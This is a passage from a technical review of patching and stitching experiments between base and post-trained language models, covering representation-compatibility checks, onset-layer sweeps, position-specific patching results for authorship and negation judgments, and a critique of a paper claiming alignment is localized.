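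Laubrock therefore treats the high values as weak evidence that the states are identical and relies more on the contrast between the text and answer positions. But two models about to give different answers should have different states at the answer position, so a low value there may reflect the behaviour under study rather than incompatibility. In Gemma 3, whose answer positions had the lowest CKA, patching the chat model's states after a statement into the base model still transferred nearly all of an improvement in judging negated statements.

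Similarity also depends on the prompts. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version by the overlap of nearest neighbours, a different measure from CKA. On web text, the two models had similar neighbours at corresponding layers throughout the network. On prompts that test instruction following, the overlap was much lower in the later layers. A check on web text may therefore overstate the similarity for an experiment that uses questions and instructions, so it is better to check on the experiment's own prompts.

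### A rotation fitted on held-out prompts

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis tests for the rotation that CKA ignores. It looks for the orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings one model's centred states as close as possible to the other's:

$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F.$$

If $X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition, the solution is $Q^* = UV^\top$. The experimenter then repeats the patching with rotated states. If the models use different coordinates, the rotation should change the result substantially.

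The held-out prompts matter because $Q$ has about 8 million free parameters in 4,000 dimensions, so it can fit the prompts used to estimate it without revealing any general relation between the models. For each of five pairs of base and chat models, Zhou fitted a rotation on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The average effect was 1.609 logits before the rotation and 1.615 after it, and it was positive in all five pairs. A global rotation therefore can't explain the effect.

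A single rotation can't correct a mismatch that differs between positions or prompts, or one that stretches some directions more than others. It also can't correct differences in the length of the states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had larger activation norms than the base model. In models that normalize the state before each attention or MLP step, a difference in length has little effect on the next step. But the steps above the patch add updates to the residual stream, and the same update changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one. Longer donor states can therefore reduce the influence of the recipient's layers even if every direction has the same meaning in both models.

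### Transfer of linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether an AI wrote it, from a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. Probe transfer means training the probe on one model's states and testing it on the other's. Unlike CKA, this test depends on the coordinates. If they had been scrambled between the two models, the probe would apply its weights to the wrong numbers and fail.

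Laubrock measured the transfer deficit, which is the loss in d′ compared with a probe trained and tested on the same model, averaged over both directions. At the text positions, the average deficit was at most 0.15 at every depth, and 94% of the individual values were no higher than 0.10. However, 89% of the d′ values for the textbook summaries and 67% for the newspaper texts were at the maximum. The short chat messages are more informative because their probes had room to get worse, and the largest deficit there was 0.16.

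The deficit at the last position of the prompt grew with depth. In the upper third of the network, it averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 for authorship judgments. The probes usually still worked to some degree, so post-training had not entirely replaced these states.

A training experiment in the same paper helps to interpret the deficit at the last position. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of authorship. For the newspaper texts, the last-position deficit in the upper layers was 0.22 with the conversations alone, 2.09 with correctly labelled judgments, and 0.86 with randomly labelled ones, although the random labels barely changed the answers. At the text positions, nearly all deficits were at most 0.02. So brief training on one kind of question can reorganize the internal states at the last position while leaving those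 at the text positions almost intact, and the size of the reorganization is a poor guide to how much the answers have changed.

The test has two gaps. A probe checks only one direction out of thousands, and the recipient's upper layers may not use that direction. Laubrock also standardized each model's states with that model's own mean and spread before applying the probe. Standardizing removes differences in the offset and scale of single coordinates, which an ordinary patch leaves in. A probe could therefore transfer perfectly even when patching gives the recipient states with the wrong offset.

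### A task that post-training left unchanged

The control task is the check most like the real experiment. The experimenter builds the same hybrids but tests them on a task that both unpatched models do about equally well. If joining the models disrupts their computation in general, the hybrids should do worse than both unpatched models.

Laubrock used true and false statements about diverse facts. For Apertus, d′ was 1.37 for the base model and 1.60 after SFT. For OLMo 2, the corresponding values were 1.78 and 1.74. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids had a d′ reliably outside the range of its two parent models. The largest deviation was 0.02 for Apertus and 0.08 for OLMo 2.

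This is good evidence against general disruption. It is weaker evidence about the authorship task, where some hybrids did fall outside the range of both parents. The models were clearly above chance on the factual statements and assigned high probability to the permitted answers. They were close to chance on the textbook summaries, so a small disturbance could change the order of the items. As Laubrock points out, the right control would be another judgment near chance that post-training had not changed, and the study didn't include one. For a stated attitude, a sensible control would be questions in the same format on which the two models give similar answers with similar log-odds.

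### Features that base and chat models share

Sparse autoencoders break a state into parts, whereas CKA and Procrustes treat it as a single vector. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and reconstructs each state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognizable concept, such as Python code. If an autoencoder trained only on a base model can reconstruct the chat model's states, the two models must use many of the same directions. The autoencoder would fail if the chat model's states were rotated, so this is a stricter test of shared coordinates than CKA.

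In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, of which 100 could be active at once. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the share of variance that the reconstructions left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base model's states to the chat model's raised it by only another 2 to 3%.

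The reconstruction was good even though the base and chat states were not always nearly identical. On the same web text, their cosine similarity was below 0.9 for 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. For these tokens, the base autoencoder's reconstruction was closer to the chat state than the base state was, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error. But only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active. For patching, this suggests that the base model's upper layers have usually received the chat model's features before, though perhaps not in the same combinations.

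Crosscoders at first seemed to show that some features exist only in the chat model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models at once. Each feature $j$ has one activation, $f_j$, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the base direction has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to reconstructing the base model's activations, so it appears to exist only in the chat model.

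Minder and colleagues showed that many of these chat-only features are an artefact of training. To keep the number of active features low, the original crosscoder adds a penalty of

$$\sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right).$$

If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, leaving the concept in the part of the base state that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. In the other case, Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept twice, once with a feature for the chat model and once with different features for the base model. Merging them would not lower the penalty.

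To detect both problems, they measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature's direction was present in the base model's reconstruction and in its reconstruction error. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features found by the original method failed this test. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, largely solved the problem.

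Some features did pass, including ones for refusals, for false information from the user and for questions about the model's own feelings. To test whether they matter, Minder and colleagues put the base model's states into the chat model's upper layers and added features from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They used KL divergence to measure how far the hybrid's predictions were from the chat model's. Adding the more chat-specific half of the selected features reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens they scored, compared with 6% for the other half.

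A base model that receives chat states may have to process some features that its upper layers never learned to use. The number of these features is uncertain. Even with its complete dictionary, the crosscoder removed only 78% of the divergence over the early tokens and 59% over full replies, so its features don't capture all of the difference between the models. The method also doesn't show whether a chat-specific feature is new or is an old one that now becomes active in different contexts.

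### States that neither model reaches on its own

Even if a pair of models passes every check, the hybrid may be off-distribution, meaning that its states differ from any that occur in normal use. When the patch covers all positions, the states at the junction are normal for the donor but may be unusual for the recipient. From the next layer onward, the states result from the recipient's weights acting on the donor's states, and they may be unlike anything either model produces on its own. When the patch covers only some positions, the states are already an unnatural mixture at the junction.

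Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple example to show how mixing creates unnatural states. In the example, all natural states lie in a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. They also found unnatural states in practice with three common kinds of intervention in single models. They didn't test patches between models, so how often the problem occurs there is an open question.

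Unnatural states aren't always harmful. Grant and colleagues call the unusual part $v$ of a state harmless if it doesn't affect the remaining computation $\psi$, so that $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for every relevant state $x$. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that normally plays no role. For instance, the base model's upper layers might respond to any unfamiliar state by favouring "No". The chat model's states would then make the base model answer "No" to the voting-age question, and the transfer share would be high even though no information about voting had been transferred.

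The donor's states were enough to change the hybrid's answer whichever pathway was responsible, but whether the chat model reaches its own answer in the same way depends on the pathway.

The compatibility checks make some versions of the objection unlikely. If the upper layers responded badly to every foreign state, the hybrids probably wouldn't have normal perplexity and a normal result on the control task. Controls with scrambled states test whether the size of the change alone is enough to produce the effect. Zhou used signed permutations, which shuffle a vector's coordinates and flip some of their signs but keep its length. These produced an effect 0.31 times as large as the full one, so the direction of the change matters, although 0.31 is not negligible. None of these tests identifies the pathway that produced the answer, and Zhou says they don't make the hybrids natural examples of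 how a model runs in deployment.

It is possible to measure directly how unusual a patched state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, records natural activations, estimates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation $a$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

By default, it flags distances above 2 and labels a flagged patch as plausibly pernicious if the patch's effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. For cross-model patching, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ should come from the recipient's states after the same layer.

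I wouldn't use these thresholds unchanged on the full residual stream. In 4,000 dimensions, a natural state from a normal distribution typically has a distance of about 63, the square root of the number of dimensions. Estimating the covariance also takes more states than dimensions, or a method that reduces the number of dimensions first. A better threshold would come from the distances of natural states left out of the estimate. The rule about large effects is also too strict here, because a patch that transfers a trained behaviour is supposed to have a large effect.

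*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests such detectors against known cases. It edits a pretrained model to add pathways that have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts, so it is clear when an intervention has activated one. It also describes an unresolved dispute about patching within a single model. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is.

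The same paper cites Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched states. This is another reason to patch between neighbouring checkpoints, whose states will usually be closer together than those of the base and final models.

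## Swapping all positions at each layer in turn

Once two models have passed the compatibility checks, the sweep takes only a few lines of code. It runs twice, with the donor and recipient roles reversed in the second run.

```
sweep(donor, recipient, items):
    for each prompt x in items:
        run donor on x; save its residual stream Z[0..L] at every position
        s_D[x] = score of donor;  s_R[x] = score of recipient
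        for k = 0 to L:
            start recipient after layer k with Z[k] at every position
            run its layers k+1 to L and its output step
            s[k, x] = answer log-odds
            m[k, x] = total probability of the permitted answers
    return s, m, s_D, s_R

into_base = sweep(donor = chat, recipient = base)
into_chat = sweep(donor = base, recipient = chat)
```

Layer 0 means the embeddings. Because the patch overwrites every position, the code can skip the recipient's layers below the patch. One sweep of a 32-layer model then takes about as much compute as 16 full runs per prompt.

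Layer numbers are often confusing because some papers count from 1 and others from 0. Laubrock counts from 1. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built hybrids of speech recognition models in both directions at every layer, and they number the layers from 1 in their formulas but from 0 in their plots. *Alignment is Localized* numbers its model's 16 layers from 0 to 15. Reporting how many of the hybrid's layers come from the donor is safer, because that number is the same under either convention.

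### Two onsets

The two directions produce different hybrids. With the chat model as donor, chat layers sit at the bottom and base layers on top, and the question is how many chat layers it takes to produce the behaviour. With the base model as donor, the question is how many base layers at the bottom it takes to remove it. For a chosen threshold $\tau$, such as 0.5, this gives two onset layers:

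$$k_{\text{produce}} = \min\{k : T_{\text{chat}\to\text{base}}(k) \ge \tau\}, \qquad k_{\text{remove}} = \min\{k : T_{\text{base}\to\text{chat}}(k) \ge \tau\}.$$

Here $T$ is the transfer share.

The two onsets can differ only if the effect of one layer's weights depends on the weights in other layers. If the effects were independent, giving layer $l$ its chat weights would always add the same amount, $c_l$, to the score. On a scale where the base model scores 0 and the chat model scores 1, $k$ chat layers at the bottom would then give a score of $c_1 + \dots + c_k$, and $k$ base layers at the bottom would give $1 - (c_1 + \dots + c_k)$. The base layers would remove exactly the share that the chat layers produce, so the two onsets would be the same.

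The chat model answers "No" to the voting-age question. Suppose its lower layers mark the question as political, its upper layers turn that mark into a "No", and both steps are needed. Replacing a few of the chat model's bottom layers with base layers would then be enough to remove the "No", because the mark would never reach the upper layers. But producing the "No" in the base model would require replacing almost all of its layers, from the bottom up, with chat layers.

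Suppose instead that the lower and upper chat layers each push the answer to "No" on their own. A few chat layers at the bottom then produce the behaviour, but removing it requires base layers nearly to the top. A researcher who ran only one direction would see an early or a late change, but couldn't tell whether the lower and upper layers act independently or rely on each other. The gap between the two curves at a given layer measures how much the lower and upper layers depend on each other.

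### Judging whether a text is AI-written

Laubrock ran the most detailed sweeps of this kind so far, on the base and SFT checkpoints of two 32-layer models, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The study is a recent single-author preprint. Its authorship corpora are not public because the students who wrote the chat messages have not yet been asked for consent, the newspaper texts are confidential, and publishers hold the copyright to the textbook summaries. Other researchers can rerun the method on their own texts, but they can't check these numbers.

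The table gives the sensitivity d′ of selected hybrids. The transfer shares follow from the reported d′ values.

| Texts | Model | Base d′ | SFT d′ | Hybrid | Hybrid d′ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook summaries | Apertus | +0.43 | −0.04 | 8 SFT layers under base | −0.50 | 1.98 |
| | | | | 8 base layers under SFT | +0.59 | 1.34 |
| | OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | 6 SFT layers under base | −0.48 | 0.95 |
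| | | | | 16 base layers under SFT | −0.01 | 1.29 |
| Short chats | Apertus | −0.23 | −0.73 | 8 SFT layers under base | −0.31 | 0.16 |
| | | | | 16 SFT layers under base | −0.70 | 0.94 |
| | | | | 8 base layers under SFT | −0.27 | 0.92 |
| | OLMo 2 | −0.07 | +0.38 | 8 SFT layers under base | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| | | | | 16 SFT layers under base | +0.27 | 0.76 |
| | | | | 4 base layers under SFT | +0.10 | 0.62 |

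On the textbook summaries, the upper layers don't determine the outcome, so SFT must have changed more than the last steps before the answer. The Apertus base model loses its ability to tell the texts apart when its lowest 8 of 32 layers are replaced with those of the SFT model. The SFT model regains the ability when its lowest 8 layers are replaced with those of the base model. The 95% intervals are wide, from −0.74 to −0.25 for the first hybrid and from 0.41 to 0.80 for the second, but they don't overlap.

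In OLMo 2, 6 SFT layers produce nearly the whole deficit, and 16 base layers remove it. The two directions used different sets of layers, so these results don't show that removal starts ten layers above where production does. With finer steps, the change builds up gradually in both models, over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and 1 to 14 in OLMo 2.

Laubrock also swapped only the attention blocks or only the MLP blocks. In Apertus, giving the SFT model the base model's attention blocks in the first 8 layers raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.17. The MLP blocks raised it to 0.18, and both together raised it to 0.59. The joint gain of 0.63 exceeds the sum of the separate gains (0.21 and 0.22), so the blocks seem to depend on each other, although the intervals are too wide to be sure. In OLMo 2, the base model's MLP blocks in the first 16 layers restored almost all of its sensitivity (−0.09), and its attention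 blocks restored less (−0.35).

On the short chats, the two onsets differ. In Apertus, 8 base layers at the bottom remove 92% of the effect of SFT, but 8 SFT layers at the bottom produce only 16% of it. Producing the rest takes up to 16 SFT layers. OLMo 2 follows the same pattern, even though SFT made its judgments of the chats better instead of worse. So on these texts the early SFT layers are necessary but not sufficient for the full effect, which also requires SFT weights in some of the layers above them. The OLMo 2 result is less certain because the gap between the two unpatched models is only 0.45.

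### Judging negated statements

SFT corrected both base models' answers for statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The statements are public, and Laubrock provides a script that reruns the main analyses.

The stitching experiment used 300 pairs of statements, one true and one false. SFT raised OLMo 2's d′ from 0.63 to 3.20. With 8 base layers under SFT layers, d′ was 3.76, so the repair was still complete, but with 16 base layers d′ fell to 0.38 and the repair was gone. SFT raised Apertus's d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the highest value possible with 300 pairs. In Apertus, 8 base layers under SFT layers did no visible damage (4.15), 12 removed more than half of the repair (1.33), and 16 removed all of it (−0.94). Reversing the order, 8 Apertus SFT layers under base layers produced 41% of the repair (1.21), and 12 produced all of it (4.15).

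The repair therefore involves layers 9 to 16 and, to some extent, the layers below them. In Apertus, these layers are deeper than those where authorship judgments on the textbook summaries change, even though both comparisons use the same two checkpoints. The onset depth depends on the behaviour and the pair of models, so there is no reason to expect SFT to "act" at a single depth.

Several of the Apertus scores are at the ceiling of d′, so the first 8 layers may matter more for removal than the flat start of the curve suggests. Log-odds would be more informative here because they have no ceiling.

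### Hybrids outside the range of both models

Several shares in the table are above 1. The Apertus hybrid with 8 SFT layers was much worse than the SFT model, and a hybrid with only the first SFT layer under base layers reached +0.73, better than either model. Laubrock tested 18 hybrids of each model on the textbook summaries. Six Apertus hybrids and four OLMo 2 hybrids were reliably outside the range of their two parent models, by up to 0.46 and 0.15 respectively.

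SFT lowers the d′ of Apertus by 0.47. When the base model's layers are replaced with SFT layers from the bottom up, replacing the first layer raises d′ by 0.30, replacing layers 2 to 8 lowers it by 1.23, and replacing the remaining 24 layers raises it by 0.46. The first 8 layers therefore account for the direction of the change, but by themselves they lower d′ by 0.93, twice the effect of the full SFT model, and the upper layers undo about half of that.

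One explanation is that stitching damages the computation. The control task on factual statements is evidence against general damage, but it can't rule out damage to judgments as close to chance as these. The other explanation is that SFT changed the lower and upper layers in ways that partly cancel. Laubrock's data can't distinguish between these explanations. On the short chats, no hybrid was outside the range, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the conclusions about those texts.

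A sweep can also fail to give a usable answer. Laubrock repeated the experiment on judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which post-training had lowered the d′ of Gemma 3 4B from 0.45 to 0.08 and raised that of Qwen3 8B from 0.06 to 0.50. The gain in Qwen3 arose gradually over layers 2 to 18. In Gemma, the effects of the middle and upper layers were not additive, and the probability of the permitted answers varied widely from one hybrid to the next, so no onset layer would describe the curve.

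### A claim that alignment sits in one middle layer

*Alignment is Localized* patches states from Llama-3.2-1B's Instruct version into the base model on 80 pairs of replies. It reports that the effect on the margin between the replies is concentrated in the middle layers, mostly at layer 8, and that early and late layers contribute little.

The stitching identity can test this. If the patch replaces the full residual stream at all positions, its effect after the last layer must equal nearly the whole difference between the two models' margins. A curve that rises in the middle layers and then stays level would meet this requirement. But the paper describes peaks in the middle layers and equates a layer's contribution with the effect of patching there, which implies that the effect drops again in the later layers.

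The reverse direction raises the same difficulty. Patching the base model's states into the tuned model after the last layer should move the margin by the same amount with the opposite sign. But the paper reports minimal change and concludes that alignment information flows one way, from the tuned model into the base model.

There are at least three ways to explain these results:

- The patch covers less than the full residual stream, for instance only some positions. Then the identity doesn't apply.
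- The two unpatched models have almost the same margin. Then the average effect of about 160 nats in the middle is far outside the range of both models and is not a transfer of the tuned model's behaviour.
- The code has a bug.

The paper gives neither model's unpatched margin, so a reader can't choose between these. Those two numbers would settle most of the question.

Its supporting analyses add little evidence. One is a LASSO regression, which predicts the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer and sets weak coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 keeps a coefficient, −0.18, so a larger distance there goes with a smaller gain. According to the appendix, the distances were standardized but the effect was centred and not scaled. If the effect is in nats, one standard deviation of distance at layer 8 therefore corresponds to 0.18 nats, compared with an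 average effect of 160. LASSO also tends to keep one predictor from a correlated group and drop the others. Distances at neighbouring layers are very likely to be correlated, so a single surviving layer is weak evidence that only one layer matters.

The other analysis keeps only the four largest components of the tuned states at layer 9 (possibly the same layer as layer 8, but counted from 1) and patches those. The average effect is 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. According to the text, the four components hold about 15% of the variance, but the table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. The two figures contradict each other if this ratio is the share of variance kept, and if it is the ratio of the two effects, it should be 1.008. It is also odd that so little is lost when only four numbers remain to tell one token from another. This suggests that the margin may be responding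 to something generic in the patched states rather than to the content of the replies.

Even a clean result couldn't be attributed to preference optimization, because the paper describes the tuned model's training inconsistently. The result would also cover only one pair of small models and 80 items that mix helpfulness with harmlessness, so it could show a middle-layer effect in this pair but not that alignment is generally localized. Laubrock found different depths for two judgments in the same pair of checkpoints. Wang and colleagues found that the depth at which hybrids of their speech models failed most differed between three models and shifted within the first ten training steps. The paper itself says that other models and data may give different results. Until someone publishes the unpatched margins, the single locus it reports shouldn't count as evidence about where post-training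 acts.

### Reporting an onset

The threshold has to be fixed before anyone looks at the curve, because the onset depends on it. For negated statements in Apertus, 12 base layers remove 56% of the repair, so the removal onset is somewhere in layers 9 to 12 with a threshold of 0.5 and in layers 13 to 16 with a threshold of 0.8. Both are correct, and a researcher who chose between them afterwards could support either an earlier or a later change. Any other choice that affects the curve also has to be made in advance. Zhou compared hybrids at one boundary per model and fixed it at roughly 60% of the depth before running the combined analysis. Wang and colleagues used the error rates of the unpatched models to decide which checkpoints to highlight before they inspected the patching curves.

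If the sweep tests only every fourth layer, the onset is a range of four layers and should be reported as one.

The first crossing of a threshold also tends to come too early. Suppose the true share is 0.3 at each of five layers, the standard error is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.5. Each layer then has a 9% chance of crossing by luck. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the five crosses would be 38%. In practice every layer uses the same items, so the errors are correlated and the risk is smaller, though not zero. One remedy is to require two or three layers in a row above the threshold.

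Requiring this also helps with curves that rise and fall. When Laubrock patched the base model's states into the Apertus SFT model at all positions, d′ on the textbook summaries was between 0.24 and 0.37 at layers 24 to 32, a share of 0.60 to 0.87, down from 1.34 with 8 base layers. The curve ends below 1 because the hybrid still uses the SFT model's final normalization and output matrix, which differ from the base model's. With a threshold of 0.9, such a curve crosses early and later drops back below. The report should give this drop as well as the first crossing.

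#### Bootstrap intervals

A confidence interval for the score at each layer is not yet a confidence interval for the onset. Laubrock gives the former, from 1,000 to 2,000 bootstrap resamples of whole source groups, so that texts derived from the same original stay together. The latter needs one more step:

1. Draw a sample of source groups with replacement.
2. Using only these items, recompute both unpatched scores and the transfer share at every layer.
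3. Find the onset of this curve by the rule fixed in advance.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the onsets.

Each resample must use the same items at every layer to preserve the correlation between layers. In some resamples, the curve may never reach the threshold, or the two unpatched models may hardly differ. The report should state how many such resamples there are, because leaving them out makes the onset look more certain than it is. To test whether the production and removal onsets differ, the experimenter can compute both on each resample and examine the distribution of the difference.

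#### Fitting a step

A different way to define an onset avoids the threshold. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, patched between two prompts within one Llama model and measured how often the answer flipped. They then fitted a curve with a single step. For values $y_k$ and a break after layer $b$, the fit minimizes

$$\sum_{k \le b} (y_k - \bar{y}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{k > b} (y_k - \bar{y}_{\text{high}})^2,$$

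where $\bar{y}_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar{y}_{\text{high}}$ are the mean values below and above the break. Each side must have at least two layers. They report the break together with the two means.

Their curves fall sharply from a high flip rate to almost zero, which suits the method. However, the method also returns a break on a gradual curve. If the share rises in a straight line from bottom to top, the best step is in the middle and explains 75% of the variance, which looks like a good fit. Researchers should therefore fit a straight line as well, and report a step only if it fits clearly better. The range of layers in which the curve rises describes the gradual changes Laubrock found over several early layers better than any single number does.

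#### Several items

The curve for a single prompt reflects the prompt's incidental wording as well as the behaviour, so a sweep needs several prompts. For an attitude, these would be questions on the same topic, with "Yes" expressing the stance of interest in some and "No" expressing it in others.

The average curve can hide how single items change. If 12 items each switch abruptly at a different layer, their average is a smooth ramp, just as it would be if every item changed a little at each layer. Plotting the curves of single items next to the average separates these two cases, at least for items on which the two models differ enough to give a stable share. A share calculated from d′ can't be broken down by item, because d′ describes a whole set of items.

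### What the onset layer locates

An onset of 8 in the producing direction means that the donor's first 8 layers are enough to carry the stated share of the difference into the recipient, which Laubrock calls an "otherwise foreign network". This doesn't show that those layers compute the difference. The lower chat layers may only change how the model represents the question, while the upper base layers turn that representation into a different answer. In that case, the base model already had the machinery to produce that answer, and the swap only supplies the input that triggers it.

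For example, twelve SFT layers were enough to make the Apertus base model judge negated statements correctly, but a linear probe could already separate true from false statements perfectly two thirds of the way up the unpatched base model's layers. The model therefore had what it needed to work out whether Bokaro is in China and to take the "not" into account before SFT. The 12 SFT layers changed whether its answer followed from that information. A sweep over all positions also can't show whether they did so by changing the states at the words of the statement or at the words after it, and Apertus and OLMo 2 differed in this respect.

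The onset also applies only to the token that the experiment scores. Loos and Eberle found that for the conventions and dispositions they studied, the fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt was enough to bring out the behaviour in an unmodified base model. The capabilities they studied mostly also needed the fine-tuned weights during generation. Such a capability could have a clear onset on a one-word answer and still be absent from a longer reply that the base model writes by itself.

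## Swapping only some positions of the prompt

A sweep over all positions replaces the states at every word at once, so it can't show which words of the prompt carry a change. On the negated statements, the results for OLMo 2 and Apertus are similar by depth, but the two models differ in which words carry the change.

Post-training can change a model's judgment about a text in at least three ways. The chat model may represent the text differently. It may represent the text as the base model does but carry different information from it to the words of the question. Or it may gather the same information and turn it into a different answer at the last position. Patching all positions at each layer could give the same onset layer in all three cases, so the experimenter patches only some positions at each layer to tell them apart.

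### Position sets and what their states contain

Laubrock's authorship prompt, here translated from German, divides into these sets:

| Position set | Tokens | What the donor's states there can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The opening sentence, which says that either a human or an AI wrote the text | The donor's reading of the task, before it has seen the text |
| Text | The text to judge | The donor's representation of the text |
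| Question | "Was this text written by a human or generated by an AI?" and the request for a one-word answer | What the donor has carried over from the text to the question |
| Answer cue | "Answer:" | What the donor has gathered just before answering |
| Last token | The final token of the cue | The state from which the donor produces its answer |

Laubrock usually swaps the question and the cue together ("the positions after the text"), but tests the question and the last token separately in some conditions.

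The states in these sets contain overlapping information even though the sets have no tokens in common. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at position $t$ after layer $k$ results from the donor's first $k$ layers at positions 1 to $t$. Patching the text positions therefore also transfers what the donor has computed from the instruction. Patching the last token transfers whatever information the donor has moved there from the whole prompt by layer $k$.

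As with stitching, some of the results follow from the architecture. The output step uses only the state at the last position, so swapping the text states after the final layer changes nothing, for any models and behaviour. Swapping them before the first layer also changes almost nothing if the two embedding tables are nearly the same. The curve for the text therefore starts and ends near 0, while the curve for the last token starts near 0 and ends near 1. Any difference that affects the output must be at the last position by the top layers, so finding it after the text there is expected. The informative results are how high the text curve rises in between and the depth at which swapping the later positions starts to have more effect than swapping the text.

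### Authorship judgments

Laubrock swapped each set of positions at 12 of the 32 layers, using the textbook summaries and the base and SFT checkpoints of both models. From layer 14 on, the states after the text accounted for the difference in d′ in both models. The text states contributed only in Apertus, and only up to layer 12.

In OLMo 2, swapping the states at the text's positions had no effect at any of the 12 layers. With the SFT model's text states, the base model's d′ stayed between −0.17 and −0.05 (−0.12 without a patch). With the base model's text states, the SFT model's d′ stayed between −0.61 and −0.44 (−0.50 without a patch). Swapping only the states after the text lowered the base model's d′ to −0.50 at layer 12 and raised the SFT model's to −0.02 at layer 14.

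In Apertus, patching the SFT model's text states into the base model transferred 22 to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12. Patching the base model's text states into the SFT model transferred 30 to 64% at layers 4 to 12. The confidence intervals excluded zero at most of these layers. The effect was gone in both directions from layer 14 on.

"Carried" describes Apertus only loosely, because the hybrids again went outside the range between the two models. Patching in the SFT model's layer 12 states at the positions after the text lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.48, below the SFT model's own −0.04, for a transfer share of 1.94.

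The instruction also mattered in the lower layers. In OLMo 2, its states alone transferred 34 to 48% into the base model at layers 6 to 10, about as much as the states after the text did. The instruction comes before the text, so its states contain no information about the text. SFT must therefore have changed how the model reads the task description, which then affected how it judged the text. In Apertus, the base model's instruction states transferred 41 to 47% into the SFT model at layers 4 to 8, but the effect in the other direction had no consistent sign.

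The instruction also makes the text effect in Apertus harder to interpret. It names the two alternatives before the text appears, so the model processes the text with the task already specified. SFT may have changed how Apertus encodes text in general, or only how it encodes text when asked to make this judgment. As Laubrock says, the data are consistent with both explanations.

#### Question or answer cue

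On the short chats, Laubrock also swapped the text positions and the positions after the text separately at layer 16. Swapping the text states changed d′ by at most 0.04, while swapping the states after the text made both base models judge much like their SFT versions. Both the loss of sensitivity in Apertus and the gain in OLMo 2 therefore occurred at the positions after the text.

According to Laubrock, the answer cue carried most of the effect and the question tokens carried little, but the example given doesn't quite fit that. Patching in the SFT model's states at the question tokens alone moved the Apertus base model from −0.23 to −0.46, which is 46% of the way to the SFT model's −0.73. The last token alone carried between a third and two thirds of the effect. These shares aren't separate parts of the effect, since the upper layers can still move information from a patched question to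 the cue.

#### Putting the question first

In the default prompt, the question comes after the text, so the text states cannot depend on the question. Laubrock therefore repeated the experiment at layer 16 with the question before the text and only "Answer:" after it. SFT still lowered d′ in both models.

Swapping the states at the text positions changed d′ by at most 0.12, and these changes were 3 to 22% of the difference between the models. Swapping the states at the cue after the text transferred the whole difference in one of the four cases (two models, two directions) and 42 to 49% of it in the other three. Swapping the states at the question before the text transferred 18 to 53% in three cases. In the fourth, it moved the Apertus base model's d′ away from the SFT model's.

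The effects of swapping each set of positions separately did not add up to the effect of swapping them all. In the Apertus base model, swapping in the SFT states changed d′ by −0.05 at the text, +0.19 at the question and −0.23 at the cue, which sums to −0.09. Swapping all positions changed it by −0.53. The positions evidently interact, so a set that has a small effect alone may still contribute more when all positions are swapped.

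### Negated statements

For the truth judgments, the default prompt already has the question first: "Is the following statement true or false?", then the statement, then a request for a one-word answer and the cue. Laubrock swept 12 layers with 100 pairs of statements. On these items, the OLMo 2 base model had a d′ of 0.34 and the SFT model 3.09. With the SFT model's states at the statement after layer 12, and nothing else changed, the base model reached 2.59. The transfer share is

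$$\frac{2.59 - 0.34}{3.09 - 0.34} = \frac{2.25}{2.75} = 0.82.$$

The states for the instruction, the question and the cue, and all the layers above, still came from the base model. Its upper layers could evidently use a negated statement once they had the SFT model's states for it. In the opposite direction, patching in the base model's states for the statement lowered the SFT model from 3.09 to 1.38, a share of 0.62.

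Over the next few layers, the repair passed from the statement to the positions after it.

| Patch after layer | Statement only | Positions after the statement only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
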